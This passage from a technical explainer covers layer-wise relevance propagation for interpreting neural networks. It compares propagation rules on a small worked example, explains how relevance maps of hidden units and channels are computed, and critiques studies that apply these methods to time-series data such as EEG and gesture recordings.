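Three rules for the first layer avoid this dependence. The w² rule divides relevance by squared weights and ignores the readings:

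$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\,R_j$$

The w² rule suits inputs that can take any value. For the small network's filter, with weights −1 and 2, the rule always assigns one fifth and four fifths of the relevance to the two inputs, whatever the recording contains. Within the span of one filter, a w² map therefore shows the filter's shape. The recording affects the map only through the relevance that reaches each first-layer unit.

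The bounded-input rule, usually written $z^{\mathcal{B}}$, uses the lowest and highest values that each input can take, $l_i$ and $h_i$:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\,R_j,\qquad q_{ij}=\begin{cases}(x_i-l_i)\,w_{ij} & \text{if } w_{ij}>0\\ (x_i-h_i)\,w_{ij} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This rule compares each value with the one that would have suppressed the unit most, then multiplies the difference by the weight. If readings in the small network can range from 0 to 3, the first value at position 1 has a weight of −1 and would have suppressed the unit most at 3. Its actual value is 1, so it counts as (1 − 3) × (−1) = 2. The second value has a weight of 2 and would have suppressed the unit most at 0. Its actual value is 3, so it counts as (3 − 0) × 2 = 6. Pixels have natural limits, but for many sensors the researcher has to choose the bounds, and the map depends on that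 choice.

The flat rule gives every input under the filter an equal share of the relevance, ignoring weights and readings. Samek and colleagues recommend it for showing which region a unit covers rather than which features inside it mattered. With a first-layer filter of length 15, each unit would spread its relevance evenly over 15 time steps.

### Eight maps of one activation

The table shows these rules applied to the same recording, with winner-take-all at the max pooling layer throughout. The last three rows use the z+ rule for the final unit and another rule for the input layer. For α2β1, position 4 passes on its full relevance even though the β term is missing.

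| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | −0.625 | 3.75 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2.125 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | −0.34 | 4.09 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | 3 |
| LRP-α2β1 | −6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| z+ | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| z+, then w² | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| z+, then bounded input (0 to 3) | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
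| z+, then flat | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The z+ rule gives the fifth value a score of zero, the same as the third and fourth values. But deleting the fifth value raises the unit from 3 to 5, while deleting the third or fourth has no effect. The w² rule gives the first value a score of 0.6, although that value lowered the unit, because squaring its weight of −1 removes the minus sign. A positive score in a w² map therefore shows that the unit takes input from that time step, but not whether the input raised or lowered the unit.

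Single deletions cannot show which of these maps is best. By the deletion standard, the five scores should be −1, 1, 0, 0 and −2, which add up to −2. The scores in a map that conserves relevance must add up to 3, so their absolute errors must total at least 5. LRP-0, LRP-γ, z+ and the three mixed schemes all have a total error of exactly 5. LRP-ε has a slightly lower total of 4.125, but only because it loses relevance, and LRP-α2β1 has a much higher total of 17.

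### Why LRP-0 becomes noisy

In a network of ReLUs, LRP-0 gives the same map as gradient × input, which multiplies each input value by the derivative of the explained activation with respect to it. The reason is a cancellation. Suppose that the relevance of every unit $k$ in some layer is its activation times a derivative, $R_k = a_k\,\partial f/\partial a_k$, where $f$ is the explained activation. This is true of the explained unit itself, whose derivative is 1. For an active unit in a network without biases, $a_k$ equals $z_k$, so the denominator of LRP-0 cancels:

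$$R_j=\sum_{k\ \text{active}}\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,z_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}=a_j\sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{jk}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}=a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

The last step is the chain rule, and the same argument then applies to the next layer down. The equality also holds through winner-take-all pooling because the derivative of a maximum, like the relevance, goes entirely to the winner. In the small network, the derivatives are the numbers $c$ that the last step of the four-step procedure multiplied by the inputs. The equality still holds with biases as long as each $z_k$ includes its own bias.

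LRP-0 therefore has the same faults as the gradient. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active, and its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. A deep network has so many of these switching points that two nearly identical recordings can have very different gradients, even when the activation barely changes, which is known as the shattered gradient problem. The relevance that reaches one time step is also a sum of positive and negative contributions from many routes, and when large contributions almost cancel, a small change can flip the sign of the total. The z+ rule avoids this cancellation because it has no negative terms.

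A small ε barely reduces the noise. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer et al., 2019) omits LRP-ε from its results because the scores were identical to those of LRP-0. A larger ε makes the map sparser by shrinking the relevance of weak units toward zero.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, measured how far different rules depart from gradient × input on time-dependent data. They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables, and computed maps at 500 points. The correlation with gradient × input was 0.95 both with LRP-ε in every layer and with LRP-γ replacing it in the next-to-last layer. Using α1β0 in that layer instead lowered the correlation to 0.68, and to 0.50 when they compared only the absolute values of the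 scores.

Applying the z+ rule in a single layer was therefore enough to change the maps substantially. Higgs and colleagues warn that rules favoring positive contributions can distort the balance between opposing effects when a network predicts a quantity rather than a class. A hidden unit's activation is also a quantity, so the warning should apply to single-unit maps. However, their network was fully connected and its input was only three numbers from one moment, so their results don't show how the rules distribute relevance along a time axis.

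### Different rules at different depths

A composite scheme uses different rules in different parts of the network. The usual scheme applies LRP-0 or LRP-ε to the fully connected layers near the output, LRP-γ or LRP-αβ to the convolutional layers, and an input rule to the first layer.

Samek and colleagues explain that the top layers compute a fairly simple function, so a rule that follows the gradient closely does little harm there and keeps the negative evidence that separates one class from another. The stacked convolutional layers are strongly nonlinear, and the separate effect of each pixel becomes hard to identify. A rule that favors positive contributions there spreads relevance across groups of neighboring pixels. The first layer needs its own rule because its inputs can be negative.

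Researchers adopted composite schemes because their heatmaps looked better. Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to measure the benefit, using photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. They checked that covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background, then measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box. The scores below correct for the size of the box, so relevance spread evenly over the image scores 1.

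| Scheme | CaffeNet, Pascal VOC photographs | VGG-16, ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Composite with α2β1, flat input layer | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Composite with α1β0, no flat layer | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| α2β1 everywhere | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| α1β0 everywhere | 1.49 | 1.61 |

The composite schemes clearly score best on CaffeNet. On the deeper VGG-16, the composite with α1β0 only ties with α2β1 applied at every layer, and it scores lower (0.690 to 0.706) without the correction for box size. LRP-0 is the best single rule on CaffeNet but the worst on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this drop to shattered gradients, but the photographs also differed between the two networks. Many Pascal VOC images contain objects of several classes, which lowers the score of LRP-αβ because it tends to mark every object.

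Later image studies disagree about which rule is best. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) varied γ in the convolutional layers of two networks and found that higher values, including the limit of infinite γ, located objects well. For object detectors, *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) used z+ in the convolutional layers and the flat rule in the first layer, but found LRP-γ more faithful on one of its networks. Otsuki and colleagues used LRP-ε in the upper blocks of a residual network and α1β0 in the lower ones, and this did about as well as LRP-ε alone. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the LRP rule that comes closest to the proposed method at locating objects is LRP-ε on VGG-16 and LRP-γ on ResNet-50.

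All these results come from image networks, and most of the scores are higher when relevance falls on a visible object. A blood-pressure series has no outline to score against. The schemes also start the explanation at the network's output. When the explanation starts at a unit in a convolutional layer instead, the calculation skips the fully connected layers and so loses the part of the scheme meant to keep classes apart. It then uses only LRP-γ or LRP-αβ until it reaches the input layer, which has its own rule.

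### What time-series researchers choose

Researchers who work with time series have mostly borrowed these schemes, and their software often limits which rules they can use. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, note that many packages offer only LRP-0 or LRP-ε, although researchers do not recommend these rules for every layer. Captum, a widely used library, has LRP-ε and no way to assign rules by layer. Anders and colleagues wrote the package Zennit to address these limits.

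*Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) explained an EEG network with "preset B" of the iNNvestigate toolbox, which applies LRP-ε to the dense layers and α2β1 to the convolutional layers. *Spatiotemporal characteristics of cortical activities of REM sleep behavior disorder* followed a published recommendation to use LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-γ in the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) used the composite scheme in geoscience, citing Kohlbrenner and colleagues.

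The 2025 machine-lifetime model in *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* is closer to a temporal convolutional network because one of its branches slides dilated one-dimensional filters over features computed from a vibration signal. The paper uses LRP-γ in the convolutional layers and LRP-ε in the linear layers. However, its printed formula for the convolutional layers differs from LRP-γ by subtracting the negative contributions in the denominator instead of adding them. At position 1 of the small network with γ = 1, this would make the denominator 13 instead of 11, and the shares would add up to only 85% of the relevance.

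There is little evidence from one-dimensional convolutional networks. Ellis and colleagues applied both LRP-ε and LRP-αβ to their sleep-stage network, which has eight convolutional layers and reads 30-second segments of signal. They wanted to find out whether brain, eye or muscle signals mattered most, not which rule to prefer. Samek and colleagues report that LRP-ε worked well on the text classifier of Arras and colleagues. That network is shallow, so shattered gradients should affect it less than they would affect a deep stack of dilated layers.

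For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest starting with α1β0 in every hidden layer, because it has no parameter to set, and trying other combinations if the task offers an objective measure of quality. They also cite a visual question-answering network on which α1β0 in every layer did better than a composite scheme. For a hidden unit, this default would hide every reading that lowered the unit's activation. Running LRP-0 or LRP-γ as well takes one more backward pass and shows whether there were any such readings.

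## How is a hidden unit explained instead of the network's output?

LRP can start at any unit, not just the network's output, because its propagation rules need only a relevance to divide and the stored activations of the layer below. To explain a hidden unit, a researcher has to choose whether to ask what made the unit active on this recording or what evidence for the network's output passed through it. The answers can be very different, because a strongly active unit can contribute nothing to the output or even count against it.

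### What made the unit active?

To explain a hidden unit, layer-wise relevance propagation sets that unit's starting relevance to its own activation, sets every other unit in its layer to zero, and applies the usual rules down to the input. The layers above play no part, so retraining only those layers would not change the relevance map.

In the five-step network of the earlier sections, position 2 of the convolutional layer has an activation of 1. The second time step contributes −3 and the third contributes 4, so the map for this unit is 0, −3, 4, 0 and 0, which adds up to 1. The output's map correctly gave the third step a score of zero, because max pooling did not select position 2, but that score would be badly wrong as an explanation of position 2 itself.

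If the ReLU has set a unit to zero, there is no activation to divide, so the unit's map is blank, as at position 3. The recording may still have affected the unit. The weighted sum at position 3 was −2, and all of it came from the third time step, which kept the unit inactive. Starting LRP from the sum before the ReLU would give the third step a score of −2. This explains why the unit was inactive rather than what activated it, and a unit with a large negative bias may be inactive even if no reading lowered its sum.

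### What evidence passed through it?

For the other question, LRP starts at the network's output. When relevance reaches the layer of interest, the researcher sets it to zero everywhere except at the chosen unit or channel, and lets the remainder continue to the input. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, developed this masking into a general method. The name reflects their assumption that a channel often stands for a recognizable concept, such as fur in photographs of animals. With $m_k=1$ for the chosen units and $m_k=0$ for all others, the share that unit $k$ passes down to unit $i$ under LRP-0 is

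$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k}\,m_k R_k$$

Masks can be combined. Selecting two channels in one layer gives the relevance that passed through either of them, while selecting one channel in each of two layers gives the relevance that passed through both. Each selection takes one backward pass.

Because relevance is conserved, the values in such a map sum to the selected channel's total contribution to the output on this input. This total can be hard to judge by eye. In a photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that the fur channel contributed more to the "dog" score than the eye channel, although the eye stood out more in the heatmap because its relevance was concentrated on a few pixels. The same could happen in a time series if one channel responds to a slow trend over many hours and another to a single spike.

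For the small network, the answers to the two questions look like this:

| Unit | Activation | Map started at the unit | Relevance from the output | Map of the evidence passing through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 5 | −1, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | −1, 6, 0, 0, 0 |
| Position 2 | 1 | 0, −3, 4, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Position 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Position 4 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | −2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, −2 |
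| Whole channel | 8 in total | −1, 3, 4, 0, 2 | 3 in total | −1, 6, 0, 0, −2 |

For a single active unit, the two maps have the same shape as long as the same rules apply below it. LRP divides whatever relevance it is given in fixed proportions, so one map is a multiple of the other:

$$R_i^{\text{through }k}=\frac{R_k}{a_k}\;R_i^{\text{from }k}$$

The factor at position 4 is −1. The fifth time step raised the unit's activation, which in turn lowered the output. With LRP-0 in the upper layers of a ReLU network, the factor is the derivative of the output with respect to the unit's activation, but other rules change it. For example, with the z+ rule at the final unit, position 4 would receive no relevance because its connection has a negative weight, so the map of the evidence passing through it would be blank.

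In a channel, the factor varies across positions, so the maps can differ in shape as well as scale. In the last row of the table, the third time step scores highest for the channel's activity but zero for the evidence the channel supplied.

### Active channels that the output does not use

Real networks have channels like position 4. Achtibat and colleagues examined several channels of an image classifier that all responded to buttons. The activations of these channels looked similar on photographs of laptops and of television remote controls, but their relevance differed. For the class "laptop", a channel that responds to keyboard layouts had high positive relevance, and two that respond to round buttons had mostly negative relevance. For "remote control", the signs were almost exactly reversed. The network was using small differences between the channels to tell the two objects apart, and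 a map started at any of these channels would have shown only that the channel had responded to buttons.

To find out what a channel does, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most. Another method is to collect the inputs on which the channel has the most relevance for a given output. In one image classifier, a channel seemed to respond to white strokes in general when images were ranked by activation. Ranking them by relevance showed that the classifier mainly used the channel for white strokes in written characters, many of them watermarks on the training photographs.

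The method was also tried on time series, using a network of one-dimensional convolutions that sorts single heartbeats into five categories. The electrocardiograms came from 47 people, and each beat filled a window of 150 samples at 125 samples per second. For a premature ventricular contraction, an early beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers, the relevant channels matched the steep fall in the signal and the rebound after it. The channel with the highest average relevance for this category responded to a high peak followed by a valley, a plausible sign of such a beat. But it carried only 4.4% of the total absolute relevance, so explaining this one channel leaves out nearly all of the network's decision.

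Relevance shows that the network uses a channel, but the channel may not be informative about the target. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) separates use from informativeness in a simulation. The inputs are DNA sequences of 512 letters, which a convolutional network processes much as it would a time series. Each of 32 filters detects one short pattern. Sixteen of the patterns affect the target, and the network's output uses sixteen filters, but only eight filters are in both groups. The paper's statistical test checks whether a channel provides information about the target that the rest of the layer does not. It identified all sixteen informative filters when applied to activations with enough data, and the eight that were both informative and used when applied to relevance.

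Ranking the filters by relevance did much worse, because it could not separate those eight from the eight useless filters that the network also relied on. The maps could not separate them either, since the useless filters produced equally clean patterns. For a temporal network, this means that a sharp map of the evidence passing through a channel does not indicate that the channel's pattern is connected to the outcome. In a real network that predicts DNA activity in 12 types of zebrafish cell, the test selected 112 of 352 channels.

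### From one unit to a whole channel

Researchers often want to know what a channel does rather than what happened at one moment, so they have to combine its units. They can do this in one backward pass by starting from several units at once, each with its own activation. The result is the sum of the units' separate maps. In the small network, the second time step gets 6 from position 1 and −3 from position 2, for a total of 3.

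The sum hides this disagreement. The second step strongly raised the channel at one position and lowered it at the next, and in a long recording such effects can cancel, leaving an important reading with a score near zero. Adding up a channel's relevance over time has the same weakness, because a channel that supports the output in the morning and opposes it in the evening can total zero.

Alternatively, one can explain only the position with the highest activation, which gives a sharper map but ignores repeated patterns. Achtibat and colleagues describe the same trade-off in choosing example inputs. Ranking inputs by the sum over positions favors those that show the pattern in many places, while ranking by the maximum favors those with a single strong instance, which can be harder to interpret because it occupies so little of the input. A threshold is a compromise that keeps every position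 where the channel responds strongly and drops the rest.

### Typical patterns in the study by Cho and colleagues

The most detailed study of single channels in temporal networks is *Interpretation of Deep Temporal Representations by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Units* (Cho, Lee and Choi, preprint, April 2020), which proposes two methods. The first uses a threshold to select each channel's most active units and describes the channel by the typical shapes of the input under them. The second starts LRP at an internal channel and repeats the calculation 300 times, each time switching off a random half of the units. The average of the 300 maps is the explanation, and the variance at each time step is its uncertainty. This variance measures how much the map depends on particular units in the lower layers. It does not give the chance that the map is wrong, because every repetition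 uses the same propagation rule and would share its faults.

In the workshop paper of August 2020, Cho and colleagues kept the method based on typical shapes and treated LRP as the method to beat. They worked with two public datasets:

| | Gestures | Smartphone activity |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps and sensors | 945 steps, 1 sensor | 128 steps, 9 sensors |
| Training recordings | 3,582 | 7,352 |
| Test recordings | 896 | 2,947 |
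| Filter lengths | 15, 11, 7 | 7, 5, 3 |
| Pool sizes | 8, 8, 4 | 4, 4, 2 |
| Test accuracy | 98.2% | 79.0% |

For each channel, the method finds the threshold that only 5% of activations across the whole dataset exceed. In each recording, it then marks the units above the threshold and takes the union of their receptive fields. A clustering algorithm called a self-organizing map sorts the resulting stretches of input, layer by layer, into 64 groups on an 8 × 8 grid, placing similar shapes near each other. Finally, the method averages the stretches in each group. It overlays this average, called the "clustered pattern of highly activated period" (CPHAP), on the recording, with a shaded band showing the group's variance at each time step.

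The threshold applies to the dataset as a whole, so one recording may have many marked units and another none. The April preprint lists a second number beside each filter and pool length, apparently the stride. With those strides and no padding, a second-layer channel of the gesture network has 53 units per recording. Each unit covers 109 time steps, close to the 102 calculated earlier from assumed strides. Five percent of 53 is fewer than three, so on average a channel's description is based on two or three stretches of each recording, which may overlap.

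The patterns are consistent with receptive fields growing with depth. In a nine-layer residual network, one first-layer channel responded to sharp falls and another to sharp rises. A fifth-layer channel responded to a W shape, which appeared as a smoother U in a seventh-layer channel. Clusters that activated the same channel also tended to be neighbors on the grid. One second-layer channel of the gesture network responded to eight clusters, all close together, which suggests that it responded consistently to one kind of pattern.

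Cho and colleagues also linked channels to classes by counting how often each pattern activated each channel and how often it occurred in each class, then multiplying the counts. In the gesture network, this strongly linked a channel that responded to a W shape to one gesture. They took this to show the channel's role in predicting the gesture, but the calculation cannot show that because it leaves out every weight between the channel and the output. The channel might count against the gesture, like the button channels on the wrong object, or it might not affect the output at all. Relevance passed down from the output and masked at the channel would show whether the channel counts for the gesture, counts against it, or has no effect.

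For comparison, they started LRP at the highly activated units of one channel and called the result channel-LRP. It colors each time step by its importance to the channel. They objected that colored points do not show what shape the network has recognized, whereas an average pattern does. That objection is fair, but the average includes everything the units could have responded to, so a prominent bump may lie in the receptive field without having affected the activation. A relevance map shows which time steps did affect it.

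### Did whole regions beat LRP?

Cho and colleagues also tested which method finds the more important parts of the input. They preserved the time steps that a method selected, altered the others, and measured how much the channel's activations changed. They counted a smaller change as a better selection. For their own method they preserved the regions found by the threshold, and for LRP the time points with high relevance. The replacement values were random draws from a normal distribution, reversed values (most likely the same readings with the sign flipped) and zeros. In a third condition, which they call "Random", they preserved nothing.

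The table gives the results for the gesture network. Each entry shows how many percentage points less the activations changed when whole regions were preserved, with its standard deviation. The column headings give the perturbation ratio.

| Alteration | Compared with | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Nothing preserved | 10.06 ± 7.08 | 11.4 ± 7.15 | 12.4 ± 7.38 |
| Gaussian noise | LRP | 5.72 ± 3.96 | 4.92 ± 2.04 | 5.11 ± 1.91 |
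| Reversed values | Nothing preserved | 17.28 ± 6.89 | 10.44 ± 10.91 | 15.03 ± 9.1 |
| Reversed values | LRP | 4.93 ± 3.72 | 0.26 ± 3.61 | 2.45 ± 2.86 |
| Zeros | Nothing preserved | 20.27 ± 6.08 | 19.29 ± 6.99 | 21.2 ± 6.92 |
| Zeros | LRP | 5.85 ± 3.5 | 0.33 ± 4.23 | −0.41 ± 3.23 |

Whole regions consistently lead LRP by about 5 points under Gaussian noise. Under the other two alterations, the lead is similar at a ratio of 0.2, but at the higher ratios it is smaller than its standard deviation, and in one case slightly negative. Cho and colleagues conclude that their method selects critical regions better than LRP does.

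The design of the test guarantees much of this lead. A unit's activation depends only on its receptive field, so a method that preserves the whole field leaves the activation unchanged, even if the rest of the recording is altered. The regions in the test are by definition the full receptive fields of the most active units, so the activations of those units cannot change, even in a network with random weights. The clustering does not affect the result either, because the regions are fixed before it begins.

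The slightly negative entry implies that either the test measured the channel's other units as well as the highly activated ones, or the preserved regions were smaller than the units' full fields. Otherwise, the change would have been zero every time and LRP could at best have tied. If the test included the other units, it partly measures what happens to units that neither method was used to explain.

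It is also puzzling that LRP did so much worse. Relevance that starts at the same units is zero everywhere outside their receptive fields. If both methods preserve the same number of time steps, the steps with the highest relevance should nearly fill those fields, and the two selections should largely coincide. The paper does not give LRP's propagation rule, treatment of negative scores or starting point in this test, and any of the three could have made the selections differ.

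Where LRP starts matters most. If it started at the network's output, its highest scores could fall anywhere in the recording, including outside the receptive fields of the channel's active units. The scores would then explain the output, while the test evaluates explanations of the channel.

Even when LRP starts at the right unit, negative scores can lead it to select time steps outside the unit's receptive field. In the small network, the unit at position 1 covers the first two time steps, which have relevance scores of −1 and 6. Keeping the two steps with the highest signed scores retains the second step and one of the three steps outside the field, because their scores of 0 are higher than −1. The first step is then set to zero, which raises the unit's activation from 5 to 6. Ranking by absolute value would have kept both steps in the field and left the activation at 5.

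The propagation rule might explain why Gaussian noise gave the clearest difference. LRP-0 gives no relevance to a reading of zero. Position 4 covers readings of 0 and 1, with relevance of 0 and 2, so selecting by relevance may leave out the 0. Setting that reading to zero or flipping its sign leaves the unit at 2, but replacing it with −3, an ordinary draw from a wide normal distribution, raises the unit to 5. An LRP selection that leaves out readings near zero would do worst under Gaussian noise, as it did at the higher ratios. This can be only part of the explanation, because it doesn't account for the 5.85 points under zeroing at the lowest ratio.

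The baseline that preserves nothing does little to distinguish between these possibilities, because beating it by 10 to 21 points shows only that preserving something is better than preserving nothing. Preserving a randomly placed region of the same size would have been a more useful comparison.

The test does support the narrower claim that preserving whole receptive fields works better than preserving scattered high-scoring points for keeping a channel's strong responses intact while the rest of a recording changes. Continuous selections can also sound more natural. The project page, *Clustered Pattern of Highly Activated Nodes*, has an audio example with the spoken word "happy". The region selected by the threshold sounds like the vowel "ae", while LRP's selection has muted gaps that can make speech sound unnatural.

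It is not yet known whether LRP correctly ranks the steps inside a receptive field. A test would have to preserve fewer steps than the field contains. For a second-layer gesture unit, it could keep 20 of the 109 steps and measure only that unit. One condition would choose the steps by relevance, and others would choose them at random or from the center of the field. This test would still have the general weaknesses of perturbation tests, described in a later section.

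### Real examples instead of averages

An average can have a shape that no recording contains. For example, if half the stretches in a group peak early and half peak late, their mean has two low humps. The follow-up study, *Interpreting Internal Activation Patterns in Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Finding Prototypes* (Cho, Chang and colleagues, 2021), replaces the averages with prototypes, actual stretches of input chosen to represent the rest. It applies the method to the gesture and smartphone data and to the FordA and StarLightCurves datasets.

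The method still begins with highly activated units and their receptive fields. It then chooses prototypes one at a time so as to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far a small set differs from a large one. For $n$ stretches $x_i$, $m$ prototypes $p_j$ and a similarity function $k$, its square is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,p_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(p_i,p_j)$$

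The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many stretches. The last term penalizes prototypes that resemble each other, so the method is more likely to cover unusual patterns as well as common ones.

The result depends heavily on the similarity function. The usual choice is a Gaussian function of the distance between the raw values, but *Prototype selection for interpreting decision-making of deep temporal neural networks* (2021), a master's thesis on the same method, reports that it groups time series badly. For example, the series 0, 5, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 5, 0 contain the same peak one step apart. The squared distance between them is 50, but the squared distance from either one to a flat line of zeros is only 25, so the Gaussian function gives each series a higher similarity to the flat line than to the other series. On the gesture data, it produced two separate groups whose prototypes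 were shifted copies of one pattern.

Cho and colleagues compare the network's own features instead. In slides on the method, *Understanding Learned Representations in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, Chang (2024) describes these features as the vector of activations at the time point in question. Cho and colleagues measure the similarity of two stretches by comparing their vectors, and they call the matrix of these comparisons a Gram kernel matrix. Two peaks shifted in time then count as similar if they produce much the same activations. This makes the groups more coherent, but it also means they reflect what the network treats as alike. Two stretches that a doctor would consider different could share a prototype because the network fails to distinguish them, which is useful to know when the network is the object of study.

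This version uses LRP alongside the prototypes. For each group, the study plots every reading's value against its relevance to the channel. The prototype shows the typical shape, and the plot is meant to show which parts of that shape the channel depends on. The points usually form upward curves, with higher relevance scores for values far from the mean.

Some of that curve may come from the propagation rule rather than the channel. LRP-0 multiplies each reading by a derivative, so a standardized reading at the mean gets no relevance whatever the network has learned, and extreme readings get more relevance for the same derivative. Plotting the derivative alone beside the relevance would show how much of the pattern remains without this multiplication.

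### A common scale for internal relevance

Relevance totals can be hard to compare between layers, because biases and the ε term absorb some relevance as it passes down through the network. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) propose a fixed scale on which the relevance in every layer adds up to 1. In the small network, position 1 would have a normalized relevance of 5/3 and position 4 would have −2/3.

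Their basic object is a walk, a path through the network that visits one unit in each layer. The relevance of a walk is the output's relevance multiplied by the fraction passed down at each step. The relevance of any set of units is the sum over all the walks that go through it. The algebra is the same as for probabilities, except that the values can be negative or larger than 1. In particular, the relevance of input $i$ given hidden unit $j$ is

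$$R(i\mid j)=\frac{R(i,j)}{R(j)}$$

In this notation, ordinary LRP computes $R(i,o)$ for an output $o$, and the map of the evidence passing through a hidden unit is $R(i,j,o)$. In a network where each layer feeds only the next, the way relevance divides below $j$ does not depend on how it arrived there, so

$$R(i,j,o)=R(i\mid j)\,R(j,o)$$

The factor $R(i\mid j)$ is the map that starts at the unit, scaled to add up to 1, and $R(j,o)$ is the unit's importance to the output, so the two maps are again proportional. But the definition sets $R(i\mid j)$ to zero when $R(j)$ is zero, so it cannot be used to explain an active unit, like position 2, that passed nothing on to the output. To explain such a unit, the calculation has to start at the unit itself.

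The framework's main use is to score groups of units in different layers together. To check the scores, Xiong and colleagues removed each group alone, then both together. If two groups affect the output separately, the effect of removing both equals the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Any difference is their joint contribution. The table shows how well several scores correlated with this difference.

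| Score | Digit network, two hidden layers | Digit network, with the input layer | VGG16, pairs of channels | VGG16, pairs of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized joint relevance | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Separate LRP scores, added | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Effect of removing the units | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Activations, added | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

These are strong results for scoring units jointly, but the baselines were weak. Xiong and colleagues had to devise them because no established method scores arbitrary groups across layers, and a sum of separate scores cannot represent an interaction. Masking both layers as Achtibat and colleagues do would rank the pairs much as the new measure does, since the usual propagation rules already come close to conserving relevance. The practical difference is that Achtibat and colleagues search step by step, choosing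 an important channel and then looking for the lower channels that feed it. Xiong and colleagues point out that this search can miss the pair with the highest joint relevance.

The evidence for normalization comes from a toy time series of 100 steps in which only step 80 determines the answer. The network is recurrent, so it reads one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward, and early readings pass through many more layers than late ones. Step 80 stood out clearly with normalized relevance, but unnormalized relevance exploded toward the start of the series.

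But the comparison used LRP-αβ with α = 1.5 and β = 0, which breaks the requirement that α − β = 1. If each layer multiplies the total relevance by 1.5, 80 layers multiply it by about $10^{14}$. The experiment therefore shows that conserving relevance matters, but most LRP rules already do this. In a temporal convolutional network, all the readings enter at the first layer, so they are all the same number of layers from the unit unless skip connections shorten some routes. Normalizing each unit's shares also has a drawback with LRP-ε, because it restores the relevance that ε was meant to absorb and turns the rule into LRP-0.

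## What do relevance maps of time series show?

LRP produces one score for each time step of each sensor, whether it starts at a hidden unit or at the network's output. Researchers usually draw these scores as colors over the recording, often red for positive and blue for negative. Most people can name the object under the red pixels in a photograph, but a red stretch of a brain signal or a sound wave is harder to interpret because different properties of the signal can produce the same colors. The applied studies in this section all explain a network's output, but the same difficulties arise when a map explains a hidden unit.

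### What the sign means

A positive score means that a reading raised the number being explained, whether the reading was high or low. In *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification*, Sturm, Bach and colleagues (2016) trained networks to tell from scalp electrodes which of two movements a person was imagining, such as moving the right hand or a foot. Before training, they reduced each electrode's signal to the strength of its 9–13 Hz rhythm and subtracted the strength just before the cue. The input was therefore positive where the rhythm had strengthened and negative where it had weakened. Either change could have positive relevance, so a reader needs the data beside the map to know which one occurred.

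When the network classified a trial correctly and confidently, relevance concentrated over the brain areas that control movement, even at single time points. When its classification was wrong or low in confidence, relevance also appeared at the back and front of the head, which Sturm and colleagues tentatively attribute to visual activity and eye movements. The standard method for this task describes each class of trials as a whole, so it cannot diagnose single trials. However, the network was fully connected, not convolutional, and it was less accurate than the standard method for eight of the ten people. Sturm and colleagues also judged the maps by eye.

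The sign also depends on which class the map explains. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation*, used recordings from electrodes inside the brains of nine people doing a memory task. Their convolutional network classified each three-second trial as low or high memory load. They then averaged one person's maps for each class. Positive relevance was concentrated in a few channels under low load, while under high load it spread over more channels in the middle of the trial and grew stronger toward the end.

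In some channels the relevance changed sign between the two averages, and Xiong and colleagues concluded that the network used those signals differently in the two conditions. But each average shows relevance to its own class's score, so a signal that always pushed the network toward "high load" would be red in the high-load map and blue in the low-load map, even if the signal were identical in both conditions. Computing relevance to the "high load" score for both groups of trials would remove this ambiguity.

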